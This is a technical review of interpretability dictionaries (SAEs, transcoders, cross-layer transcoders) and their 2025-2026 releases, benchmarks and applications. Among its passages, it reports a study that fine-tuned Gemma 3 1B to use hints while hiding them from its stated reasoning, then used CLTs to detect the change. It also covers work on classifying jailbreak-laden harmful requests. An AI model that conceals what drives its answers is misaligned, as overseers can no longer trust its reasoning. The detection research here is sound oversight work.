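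The best evidence for the claim comes from Karvonen and colleagues, who found much less absorption in Matryoshka SAEs than in other kinds. But they tested other SAEs, for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, which were trained without Google's frequency penalty. It is reasonable to expect some of the same benefit in Gemma Scope 2, though how much depends partly on the undisclosed prefix sizes and weights.

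In an outside study of Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, Bolik and colleagues found that some latents that fire on a noun stop firing when an adjective comes before it. They used SAEs for all five model sizes, with 16K and 262K latents and all three sparsity levels. Absorption could be the cause, since a latent for "yellow shovel" could take over from one for "shovel". But they didn't measure absorption, and attention could also explain the change.

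*HiPACE* (2026) distinguishes three meanings of absorption and argues that the improvement reported for Matryoshka SAEs concerns only one of them. It also derives a possible cost, using a simplified model in which $k$ specific concepts share a general one and each adds a component of size $\alpha$. An ordinary SAE can represent them with $k$ latents that each include part of the general concept, at a penalty of $k\lambda$. If it keeps only a general latent, the penalty falls to $\lambda$ but the error rises by $k\alpha^2$. The specific latents are therefore worth keeping as long as

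$$\lambda<\frac{k}{k-1}\,\alpha^2.$$

In a Matryoshka SAE whose first latent represents the general concept, each specific latent adds a penalty of $\lambda$ and reduces the error by $\alpha^2$, so it fires only if $\lambda<\alpha^2$. With two specific concepts, an ordinary SAE keeps them up to a penalty of $2\alpha^2$. This argument assumes that the first latent learns the general concept, which training doesn't guarantee. If the argument holds in real models, Matryoshka SAEs lose specific concepts sooner than ordinary SAEs as they become sparser, and the suite's "small" dictionaries would be the most likely to lose them.

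## How the releases were used in 2026, and what later suites chose

Transcoders, Matryoshka training and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) were each developed to fix a technical flaw in SAEs, but none directly addressed the complaint that SAEs perform worse than simpler methods on practical tasks. Two studies from early 2025 documented that complaint in detail, and later work has only partly answered it. Researchers got more from the new releases when they used them to trace computations or compare models, which a simple classifier can't do. Alibaba's Qwen team nevertheless went back to plain SAEs for its large suite, Qwen-Scope.

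### SAE latents against linear classifiers

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested whether classifiers work better on SAE latents than on raw activations. The team collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines, and recorded Gemma 2 9B's activations at layer 20 on the last token of each text. They trained sparse probes on 16 or 128 Gemma Scope latents each. For comparison, they trained classifiers on the raw activations with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

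For each task, the team chose the method that scored best on validation data, as someone with a real task would, because picking the best SAE classifier by its test score would have overstated how well SAEs perform. They then tested whether adding SAE classifiers to the options improved the test results. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE classifier was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. SAEs gave no meaningful improvement with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, and they often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts.

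One latent shows how the last problem can arise. It detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, where AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a positive example above a negative one. On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64, because the latent didn't fire on the French phrase.

An earlier positive result may have depended on a weak baseline. SAE classifiers that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When they could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, they beat last-token baselines on 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use the whole text.

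In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results on a safety task, detecting harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some requests included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to stop a model from refusing. A linear classifier on the residual stream was almost perfect, even on a final test with datasets and jailbreaks not used in training. No single SAE latent could fit the training data. About 20 latents together could, and they also worked on similar new prompts, but they did clearly worse on the final test.

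Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear classifier given the SAE's full reconstruction was also significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the SAE had discarded relevant information, not just split it among many latents.

Both teams found SAEs useful for spotting bad data. Smith and colleagues noticed that their harmful and harmless examples were formatted differently, and corrected this before the comparison. The other team found a latent that fired on ungrammatical sentences labeled as grammatical in a standard grammar dataset. A majority vote of three language models classified 25% of a sample of the labels as wrong. But logistic regression exposed the same labeling problem, so the SAE's advantage was mostly convenience.

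Google DeepMind's team gave lower priority to basic SAE research after these and other negative results. They had similar doubts about transcoders and crosscoders, but called Matryoshka SAEs a hopeful sign. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to the choice of test. He argued that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not produce better classifiers, because a classifier that uses fewer concepts won't necessarily generalize better. One of the Google researchers replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concept or that the model had no such concept.

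The new objectives have had only limited tests of this kind. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared eight SAE training methods on Gemma 2 2B and found a slight upward trend for newer methods, including Matryoshka training, but it was not statistically significant. A follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warns that better reconstruction may be a poor guide to practical usefulness.

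The closest test for transcoders is in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, which looked for 1,500 bigrams (pairs of adjacent words or tokens) in the first six layers of several models. For each bigram, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the best single latent and checked whether the text that activated it most contained the bigram. In Qwen3 4B, it did for 21.7% of bigrams with a Matryoshka transcoder and 2.6% with a plain one. Matryoshka training made the chosen latents easier to recognize but not much better as classifiers, since the two transcoders had similar AUCs.

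### Checking reasoning steps

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, used attribution graphs to test transcoders on a practical task that had not been tried with SAE classifiers. They tried to detect wrong steps in a model's chain of thought. They trained a TopK transcoder for every MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, replaced the MLPs with these transcoders, and made a graph for each reasoning step. From each graph, they recorded measures such as the number of active latents, their strengths, how densely they were connected, and the model's confidence in its output. An ordinary classifier then used these measures to predict whether the step was correct.

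| Task | AUC (%), graph classifier | AUC (%), best other method | AUC (%), linear classifier on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 75.9 | 58.8 | 52.9 |
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 | 54.2 |
| School math problems | 70.2 | 62.6 | 55.9 |

The linear classifiers scored close to chance (50%), so this task is very different from detecting harmful requests. But their only input was each step's average activation, while the graph classifier also used the model's output confidence, so its lead may not come entirely from the transcoders. The graph classifier is also not accurate enough for routine use. On school math problems, a threshold that catches 95% of wrong steps also flags about 80% of correct ones. Zhao and colleagues say the method takes too much computation to be a practical checker, and the signs of an error differed considerably between tasks.

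They also corrected some faulty reasoning by changing individual transcoder latents, which is better evidence that the graphs contain causes of errors. The study needed transcoders because ordinary SAEs don't give a fixed path through each MLP, but it didn't need Matryoshka training or cross-layer decoders.

### Finding where an agent's memory fails

In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used transcoders to study AI agents that keep notes between conversations. Such an agent extracts facts from a conversation (Write), decides whether to add, update or delete a stored fact (Manage), and later answers from its stored facts (Read). A failure at any of these steps can go unnoticed. In one case, Qwen3 0.6B overwrote a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking.

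The team made 200 graphs per operation for each of four Qwen3 models, using the per-layer transcoders that Hanna and Piotrowski had released. They looked for latents that recurred across graphs, then zeroed the top ten on new examples. The table shows how much more this changed the probability of the model's answer than zeroing ten random latents from the same layers did. They repeated the test on two Gemma 3 models with Gemma Scope 2 transcoders.

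| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that small models can route memories before they can reliably extract or use the facts. The pattern appears in both families, but a fixed set of ten latents can miss computation distributed across many latents. On Qwen3 8B, zeroing 100 latents instead of ten raised the Write effect from 0.22 to 0.36. Qwen3 0.6B's active latents were spread over ten layers, and the model still answered 34% of questions correctly, so it must do some extraction and reading that the test didn't detect.

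They also used the difference between the Manage latents and the other two groups to identify which operation had failed. This method was right 76.2% of the time, slightly more often than a language model that read the agent's records (73.1%) and more often than a classifier trained on the model's activations (67.4%). Finding the circuits required transcoders, but once researchers know which distinctions matter, SAE latents might be enough for the diagnosis.

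### Seeing what fine-tuning changed

In *Believe it or Not*, presented at ICML 2026, Singhal and Kumar used the CLTs in Gemma Scope 2 to look for hidden behavior. They trained Gemma 3 1B to use hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning the hints in its reasoning. The trained model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without. They then applied the original model's CLTs to the fine-tuned model, expecting them to reconstruct computation learned in fine-tuning poorly.

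The errors were concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two latents fired on every tested prompt in the fine-tuned model and never in the original. But only about a tenth of the change was specific to hints, and the CLTs couldn't separate that part from harmless changes in answer format. Singhal and Kumar also found that the errors for correct and misleading hints had a correlation of 0.971, and took this as proof that the model hides hints regardless of their content. The correlation doesn't prove this, because format changes common to both conditions could produce nearly the same value.

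A transcoder is a sensible choice for studying fine-tuning, because an SAE could miss a change in computation if the fine-tuned layer writes the same directions as before in response to different inputs. Researchers who have both models can locate the changed layers without a dictionary by giving each original MLP the input its fine-tuned counterpart receives and subtracting one output from the other.

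Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, trained a dictionary on exactly that difference. Their transcoder $T$ runs alongside the original MLP in each layer, and training pushes the sum towards the fine-tuned MLP's output:

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x)+T(x)\approx\text{MLP}_{\text{tuned}}(x).$$

They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. The adapters only had to capture the differences between the two models, which is a much easier task. With an average of only 0.1 active latents per layer, or about three per token across 28 layers, the adapted model predicted the reasoning model's top next token 86.4% of the time. With the original MLPs and no adapters, the figure was 71.5%.

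A language model sorted a sample of 7,000 latents and judged that about 48% concerned general language, 37% technical subjects, and only 8.6% reasoning specifically. Hu and colleagues also traced the production of words such as "wait" to about 5,600 latents, 2.4% of the total. Removing these from the adapters cut response length by more than half, and accuracy did not fall on three of four benchmarks. The study depended on the transcoder objective because an SAE has no natural way to represent only what a layer's new weights add.

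### A stress test of open CLTs

Anthropic had reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes by choosing a candidate word at the line break, before it writes the line. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce this with six open CLTs on four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Jacopin suppressed latents for the expected rhyme and activated one for a different rhyme, at one token position at a time.

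Every combination of model, CLT and rhyme had only one effective position, at or next to the end of the prompt rather than at the line break. With the Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B CLTs from circuit-tracer, the new rhyme's probability rose to 0.48 and 0.85, respectively. On the Qwen3 models it never reached 0.01. Two CLTs for Qwen3 0.6B gave maximum probabilities of about 0.009 and 0.0000015 for the same family of rhymes. Jacopin attributes such differences to the CLTs, although the choice of latent matters too. In one test, changing one latent increased the effect from 3.5 times the baseline to more than 33,000 times.

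The failure to find planning probably doesn't come from the CLTs alone. Jacopin also replaced the model's entire residual stream at the line break with the one from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with four without the replacement. Models this small may not plan at the line break. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which used the per-layer Qwen3 transcoders, argues that planning appears as models grow.

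### When a set of latents is the unit of analysis

Bolik and colleagues, who found that adjectives switch off some of a noun's latents in Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, also tested whether a word's full set of active latents reflects human concepts. They measured the similarity of two words by the share of active latents the words had in common. Grouping words this way did not recover categories such as "bird" more reliably than grouping them by raw activations. Within a category, the similarities were essentially unrelated to people's judgments of how typical each member is, for example that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

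Earlier research found that raw activations also capture typicality poorly, so the second result may reflect the model more than the SAE. An ordinary SAE would have been enough for this study, which used no cross-layer latents or transcoders and didn't isolate the effect of Matryoshka training.

Bolik and colleagues point out that a TopK SAE can't pass their adjective test even in principle. If "shovel" already activates $K$ latents, any new latent for "yellow" has to displace one of them. This matters for anyone who treats active latents as an inventory of what a text contains, one of the uses proposed for Qwen-Scope.

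### Qwen-Scope's return to plain SAEs

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a suite of SAEs for seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. Six are base models, and one is instruction-tuned. Each SAE reads the residual stream at one layer, and the suite covers every layer. The dictionaries have 32K to 128K latents and use TopK with $K$ set to 50 or 100.

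The Qwen Team wanted tools for developing models, and most of its examples need only one layer at a time:

- **Steering.** When a model mixed Chinese into an English answer, suppressing one latent for Chinese removed the mixing. Activating another latent shifted a modern Chinese story towards a classical style.
- **Evaluation.** If new questions in a benchmark soon stop activating new latents, many of the questions may be redundant. Across 17 benchmarks, a score based on this idea had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with how well small subsets preserved the ranking of 26 model checkpoints.
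- **Classification.** A rule that called a text toxic if any of a few chosen latents fired reached an F1 score above 0.90 on English examples.
- **Training.** The team penalized latents for unwanted languages during fine-tuning. It also used repetition latents to make a model produce endless loops, then trained the model against those examples.

The benchmark result suggests that counting latents can be useful even if the set of active latents isn't a faithful list of concepts. The toxicity result is less informative by itself, because a linear classifier might do as well or better. Matryoshka training might still help such a rule, since absorption could result in a general toxicity latent failing to activate on particular insults.

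Qwen-Scope also excluded extremely large activations from training. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the exact cutoff is not public, which makes it harder for others to measure the SAEs' reconstruction error under the same conditions.

In June, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) described SAEs for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. The SAEs cover the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, and their training data is public, but the suite has no transcoders.

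### Adding attention and making CLTs cheaper

OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University, instead extended circuit tracing to attention. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia supported the group's "complete replacement model" of Qwen3 1.7B. The model combines transcoders with Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention) units, which split the attention layers into sparse parts much as transcoders do for MLPs. For each Lorsa unit in a graph, the site lists the pairs of latents that contributed most to its attending from one token to another. A graph of the "Aunt Sally" example would need this kind of information to show that the two occurrences of "Aunt" had matched.

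*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) is an open-source library designed to reduce the resources needed to train cross-layer transcoders. It stores activations as 8-bit integers and compresses them, which reduced the storage for Llama 3.2 1B's activations on 300 million tokens from about 20 terabytes to 4. It also divides the latents among GPUs and, once few latents are active, fetches only the decoder weights of those latents.

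With these methods, the team trained a CLT with 65,536 latents in each of 16 layers in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. The CLT has 136 decoder matrices with about 18 billion weights in total, while the model it was trained on has about 1 billion parameters. Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8 for the library's CLTs. Storing activations in 8 bits introduces an error of 12.5%. When they tried training directly for a high replacement score, the results were unstable and noisy.

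Zhuo and colleagues extended public CLTs to a larger model, Qwen3 8B, when ByteDance released their weights in November 2026. The CLT has 32,768 latents in each of 36 layers. It selects the same number of latents for every token, so training can skip the inactive decoders without handling a changing number of active ones, which made each step 2.9 times faster.

They also tested two training choices used in Gemma Scope 2. With Google's quadratic sparsity penalty, the number of active latents in their JumpReLU CLT stalled above its target, because the penalty's slope shrinks near the target and the reconstruction loss then outweighs it. In that CLT, 41.2% of latents were dead, compared with 3.2% in the released CLT. Better tuning might have helped but would have required repeated training runs.

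BatchTopK's problem was that it lost accuracy when the team replaced batch selection with fixed thresholds after training. The FVU rose from 26.98% to 29.04%, and the number of active latents fell from 360 to 289. The team had set each latent's threshold using only batches in which that latent fired, so the thresholds were too high, especially for latents that rarely fired. Gemma Scope 2's multi-layer dictionaries also went from BatchTopK to fixed thresholds, and could have lost some accuracy in the same way.

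### The main open releases

By late November 2026, Neuronpedia also listed SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen3.5, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, mostly from individual researchers. New transcoders tended to accompany particular studies. For example, *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) came with newly trained transcoders in October and reused the existing ones for Qwen3.

The table marks Matryoshka training, skip connections and cross-layer decoders where a release is known to include them.

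| Date | Release | Models | Dictionaries | Matryoshka | Skip | Cross-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | gpt2-transcoders | GPT-2 small | Transcoders | – | – | – |
| July 2024 | Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B | SAEs; transcoders for 2B | – | – | – |
| Oct 2024 | Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | SAEs, transcoders | – | – | – |
| Jan 2025 | EleutherAI skip transcoders | Llama 3.2 1B, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Transcoders | – | Yes | – |
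| 2025 | SAEBench | Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M | SAEs | Some | – | – |
| Aug 2025 | circuit-tracer CLTs | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | CLTs | – | – | Yes |
| Aug–Nov 2025 | circuit-tracer Qwen3 set | Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | Transcoders | – | – | – |
| Dec 2025 | Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M to 27B | SAEs, transcoders, crosscoders; CLTs for 270M and 1B | Yes | With and without | Some |
| 2026 | bluelightai CLTs | Qwen3 0.6B, 1.7B | CLTs | – | – | Yes |
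| Feb 2026 | Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Transcoders | – | – | – |
| Spring 2026 | Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | SAEs | – | – | – |
| April 2026 | OpenMOSS replacement model (on Neuronpedia) | Qwen3 1.7B | Transcoders, sparse attention units | – | – | – |
| June 2026 | Qwen3-Instruct SAEs | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B, 8B | SAEs | – | – | – |
| Nov 2026 | ByteDance CLT | Qwen3 8B | CLT | – | – | Yes |

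### Which dictionary for which job

A linear classifier on the residual stream is the best starting point for detecting a concept that people can label, given the results on 113 tasks and on harmful requests. SAEs are more promising when the right labels don't exist. Marks points to tasks like SAEBench's test for spurious correlations, where a researcher can remove a classifier's gender latents without any data that separates gender from profession. He concedes that deleting gendered words also worked well there, so the case for SAEs still has to be tested on a harder task.

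A residual-stream SAE is usually enough for exploring a dataset or steering a model. A Matryoshka SAE is better when a general latent must not miss cases, because it has much lower absorption rates on the first-letter task. JumpReLU is better than TopK for counting or comparing sets of latents, because TopK fixes the size of every set.

A transcoder is the right tool for tracing how an MLP turns one concept into another. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested this in a model whose true features are known. The transcoder's reconstruction error was 0.01, versus 0.038 for an SAE, and its output directions were closer to the true ones (an average cosine similarity of 0.71 versus 0.47). The transcoder also did better than the SAE with Matryoshka training.

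On real models the difference in accuracy is smaller. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared the two in an image generator, using matching designs and training, and found that transcoders performed equally well or modestly better in all six settings. Shi and colleagues note that the 2024 results on language models conflict. The ability to trace a computation is therefore a stronger reason to choose a transcoder than its reconstruction error.

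A CLT is useful for a short overview of how a model processes a prompt, since merging duplicate latents gives shorter paths and higher replacement scores. Per-layer transcoders are safer for checking whether the model takes a particular intermediate step, because a CLT can skip that step. Open per-layer transcoders also cover more models above 1 billion parameters. Given the large differences Jacopin found, anyone planning interventions with an open CLT should first check that its latents can change the model's output.

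Hu and colleagues' adapters are the most direct option for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, but they capture only changes in the MLPs. The OpenMOSS model is the only release in the table built to explain why a model attended to a particular word, and it covers only Qwen3 1.7B.

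## Whether learned dictionaries add anything to the model's own neurons (2026)

Several works in 2026 found that neurons in recent models are about as good as SAE latents for tracing a circuit, and that many transcoder latents are near copies of single neurons. These findings challenge the argument for dictionaries, which is that a model's own neurons each respond to too many unrelated things to explain what the model does. Dictionaries still reconstruct a layer more accurately and have more units for narrow concepts.

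### Circuits made of neurons

In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with the Llama Scope SAEs on subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "like" to "likes". The team estimated how much each unit contributed to this preference, kept the $k$ units with the largest contributions, and set all the others to their average values. They then measured how much of the preference was left:

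$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the average difference between the scores of the right and wrong verbs, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit working normally, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit set to its average. If $m$ is 4 for $M$, 3.6 for $C$ and 0.5 for $\varnothing$, faithfulness is $3.1/3.5\approx0.89$. The team also ran the reverse test, setting only the circuit's units to their averages, which should destroy the model's preference for the right verb.

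Neurons did poorly in earlier comparisons in large part because those comparisons used the MLP's output, where the second matrix has already mixed the neurons together. When Arora and colleagues used the activations before that matrix, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They suggest that this is because the nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, which encourages the model to align its concepts with individual neurons, while nothing encourages this in the output.

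SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller, but a better way of estimating each unit's contribution closed the gap. The team had started with integrated gradients, which moves a unit in small steps from its value on a contrasting sentence ("The athlete that the manager") to its value on the original. At each step it measures how strongly the unit affects the verb preference, and it averages the results. The method needs one backward pass per step, ten in these experiments, and its estimates are noisy in deep models.

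The replacement, RelP (relevance patching), needs only one backward pass. Like Anthropic's attribution graphs, it holds the attention scores and normalization factors constant, but it also holds constant the nonlinear factor inside each neuron. The remaining computation is linear except where a neuron in Llama multiplies two values that it computes from the input. Suppose these values are 4 and 3 and the frozen factor is 1, so the activation is 12. Multiplying each value by the activation's slope with respect to it would credit each with 12, or 24 in total. RelP halves the credit at every product, so each value gets 6 and the contributions add up to the true activation.

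With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. RelP only slightly improved results for SAEs on MLP outputs and didn't help SAEs on the residual stream. Arora and colleagues found the same pattern when they traced circuits without contrasting sentences. On the task of naming the capital of the state a given city is in, they found small groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for steps such as getting from the city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the answer.

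Neurons also avoid the problem that led Dunefsky and colleagues to transcoders, because a path traced from neuron to neuron does not skip any computation inside the MLP. The full set of neurons reproduces the layer exactly, so it needs no error node. However, agreement is a simple task with two possible answers, and the main comparison was with SAEs, which are not the dictionaries normally used to trace computation through an MLP.

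### When a latent is a copy of a neuron

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October), Shabalin and Piotrowski compared 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, including several from Gemma Scope 2, with the models' own neurons.

To compare a neuron with a latent, they first had to give the neuron a single encoder direction. All these models have gated MLPs, in which a neuron computes a gate value $g=w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x$ and a second value $u=w_{\text{up}}\cdot x$, and its activation is $\sigma(g)\,u$. When $g$ is large, $\sigma(g)\approx g$, and the activation changes with the input in the direction

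$$u\,w_{\text{gate}}+g\,w_{\text{up}}.$$

This is $3(w_{\text{up}}+w_{\text{gate}})$ if $g$ and $u$ are both 3, and $3(w_{\text{up}}-w_{\text{gate}})$ if $g$ is 3 and $u$ is −3. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, one for strong positive activations and one for strong negative ones. The 10,240 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B become 20,480 units, and keeping only the few dozen most active turns the MLP into a kind of narrow TopK transcoder.

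A *neuron feature* is a latent whose encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 depending on the test. Two random directions in Gemma 3 4B would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. In most of the transcoders, the neuron features formed a distinct cluster, so the category is not an artifact of the exact cutoff.

The table shows how common they were in Gemma Scope 2 transcoders with 262K latents and low L0, at a layer two-thirds of the way through each model. The cutoff was 0.6.

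| Model | Share of latents | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The shares of activations are much larger because neuron features fire, on average, more than ten times as often as other latents. The increase with model size is less certain. The number of neurons per layer grows from 6,912 in the 1B model to 21,504 in the 27B model while the number of latents stays the same, so we would expect more copies. But with a cutoff of 0.7 and an average over the second half of the layers, the shares of activations don't rise steadily: they are 48%, 53%, 43% and 55%. "About half" is a safer summary for Gemma Scope 2. Across all 13 transcoders, this stricter measure ranges from 14% to 59%.

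Neuron features are also common in attribution graphs. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of the latents for every transcoder tested except one for Llama 3.2 1B, which was just under 40%. Pruning the graphs to the most influential latents didn't remove the neuron features. In the first third of the layers, they made up at most 33% of the latents, and heavier pruning usually lowered that share, so a dictionary may still add more in those layers.

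A neuron feature differs somewhat from its neuron. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fired about a third as often as its neuron was among the 32 most active, so the feature captured only some of the neuron's uses.

### Do the other latents reflect the model?

Latents that don't copy neurons should reappear in separate training runs if they represent something real. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted the latents in one transcoder that had a close match in the other.

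| Latents in the transcoder | Latents that recurred | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32K | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 128K | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 1M | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Making the dictionary about thirty times as large added only about 12,000 recurring latents, which brought the total close to the 20,480 units that the layer's neurons already provide.

In JumpReLU transcoders with 262K latents, about 67,000 latents recurred but only about 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 80% of the recurring latents were something else. Shabalin and Piotrowski's claim that only neuron features recur reliably therefore fits their TopK transcoders much better than JumpReLU ones, the kind used in Gemma Scope 2. They leave the other recurring latents for later work.

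Another test compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's. A Jacobian records how much each output changes with each input, and Olah had used it to show that a transcoder can get the right output by the wrong mechanism. For a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder on the same layer, the two Jacobians had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other latents together reached only about 0.05. In late layers, an equal number of the model's strongest neurons matched or beat the whole transcoder.

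This test favors neurons because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each neuron, so keeping the strongest neurons keeps some of those terms exactly. The test also covers only small changes to the input, and Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they didn't check how faithful the transcoders are under larger interventions. Even so, a score near zero is a poor result for latents that are supposed to describe what the layer computes.

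The starting weights provide further evidence. In a TopK transcoder with 262K latents, the typical neuron feature kept almost none of its random starting direction, whereas the other latents' encoders had a median similarity of 0.48 to their starting directions. When the team started the encoders at neuron directions instead, training reached the same loss sooner, and the share of latents whose encoder had a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%. Two very different dictionaries can therefore fit a layer equally well, and the loss is not enough to determine which is closer to the model's own computation. JumpReLU again behaved differently, with most of its active latents moving far from where they started.

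In a preliminary check of two open cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), the more a latent used its decoders for later layers, the less it resembled any neuron (correlations from −0.59 to −0.93). Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, as Lange and colleagues had argued. But a CLT latent that correctly merges the work of several layers wouldn't match a single neuron either, so the correlation is consistent with both explanations.

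### Where each one does better

Keeping only the strongest neurons is a bad way to replace an MLP. On Gemma 3 4B it gave an FVU above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output. Ameisen and colleagues had similarly found that neurons were much worse than transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained one matrix for each layer to correct the pruned output:

$$\hat{y}=W_{\text{recon}}\,y_{\text{pruned}}.$$

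With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence from the original model than transcoders did, although their FVU was still much higher. Adding a linear path from the layer's input lowered the FVU but not the KL divergence. The paper concludes that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behavior.

That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is uneven because the correction matrix was trained partly on the KL divergence itself, and the transcoders received no such correction. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reduced the KL divergence of GPT-2 transcoders by about 40% by fine-tuning them on the model's predictions. A fairer test would correct both in the same way.

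Neurons did well in sparse probing on the same 113 classification tasks where SAEs had failed to beat ordinary classifiers. The table shows the average AUC for classifiers limited to one neuron or one latent, and the number of tasks on which neurons or latents did clearly better. The rest were ties.

| Model and transcoder | Neuron AUC | Latent AUC | Neurons better | Latents better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
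| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Scope (32K) | 0.883 | 0.843 | 79 | 15 |
| Gemma 3 4B, Gemma Scope 2 | 0.877 | 0.849 | 70 | 18 |
| Qwen3 8B, circuit-tracer set | 0.876 | 0.829 | 83 | 13 |
| Gemma 2 2B, skip transcoder | 0.872 | 0.802 | 87 | 8 |

The gap narrowed when classifiers could use more units. With 16 units on Gemma 3 4B, classifiers scored 0.919 using neurons and 0.907 using latents.

Transcoders consistently won on tasks that involved particular word pairs, so the team built its test from 1,500 bigrams, such as "social security". The counterexamples contained only one of the two words. In Gemma 3 4B, the chosen latent's strongest example contained the pair 75.6% of the time. For neurons the figure was 0%, even though classifiers on a few neurons separated the examples very well. A neuron can be useful for classification if it fires a little more on "security" after "social", even if it fires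 most strongly on something unrelated.

On Qwen3 4B, neurons matched 0.6% of the pairs, close to the plain TopK transcoder's 2.6% but far below the Matryoshka transcoder's 21.7%. Gemma Scope 2 also used Matryoshka training, which may explain part of its high score.

Gemma Scope transcoders, but not TopK ones, also still have higher replacement scores than neurons at practical graph sizes. Neurons reach a perfect score only when the graph includes all of them, which makes it too large to read.

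To measure interpretability, the team showed Claude Haiku 4.5 texts that activate two units and asked which unit a new text belonged to. With texts from the top of the activation range, Haiku did about as well for neurons as for latents. With texts from the whole range, its accuracy fell noticeably further on neurons than on latents. A description of a neuron based on its strongest examples therefore covers only part of what the neuron does.

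Mixture-of-experts models may strengthen the case for using neurons rather than transcoders. These models have many small MLPs, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. A layer of Qwen3.5 35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, half the number of latents in a typical transcoder. A transcoder that the team trained on one such layer had copies of only about a quarter of the neurons. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the neurons in the selectively used experts matched word pairs 20.1% of the time, close to the Matryoshka transcoder's result on Qwen3 4B. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with fewer than four times as many latents as the layer has neurons, which in practice means not using them on mixture-of-experts models.

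### Familiar circuits, seen both ways

Neurons and latents can correspond closely, as they do for addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier work had traced addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, and setting them to zero reduced the model's accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 latents in a Llama Scope transcoder that write to the same part of the residual stream as those neurons. Removing the latents' contributions reduced accuracy to 30.6%.

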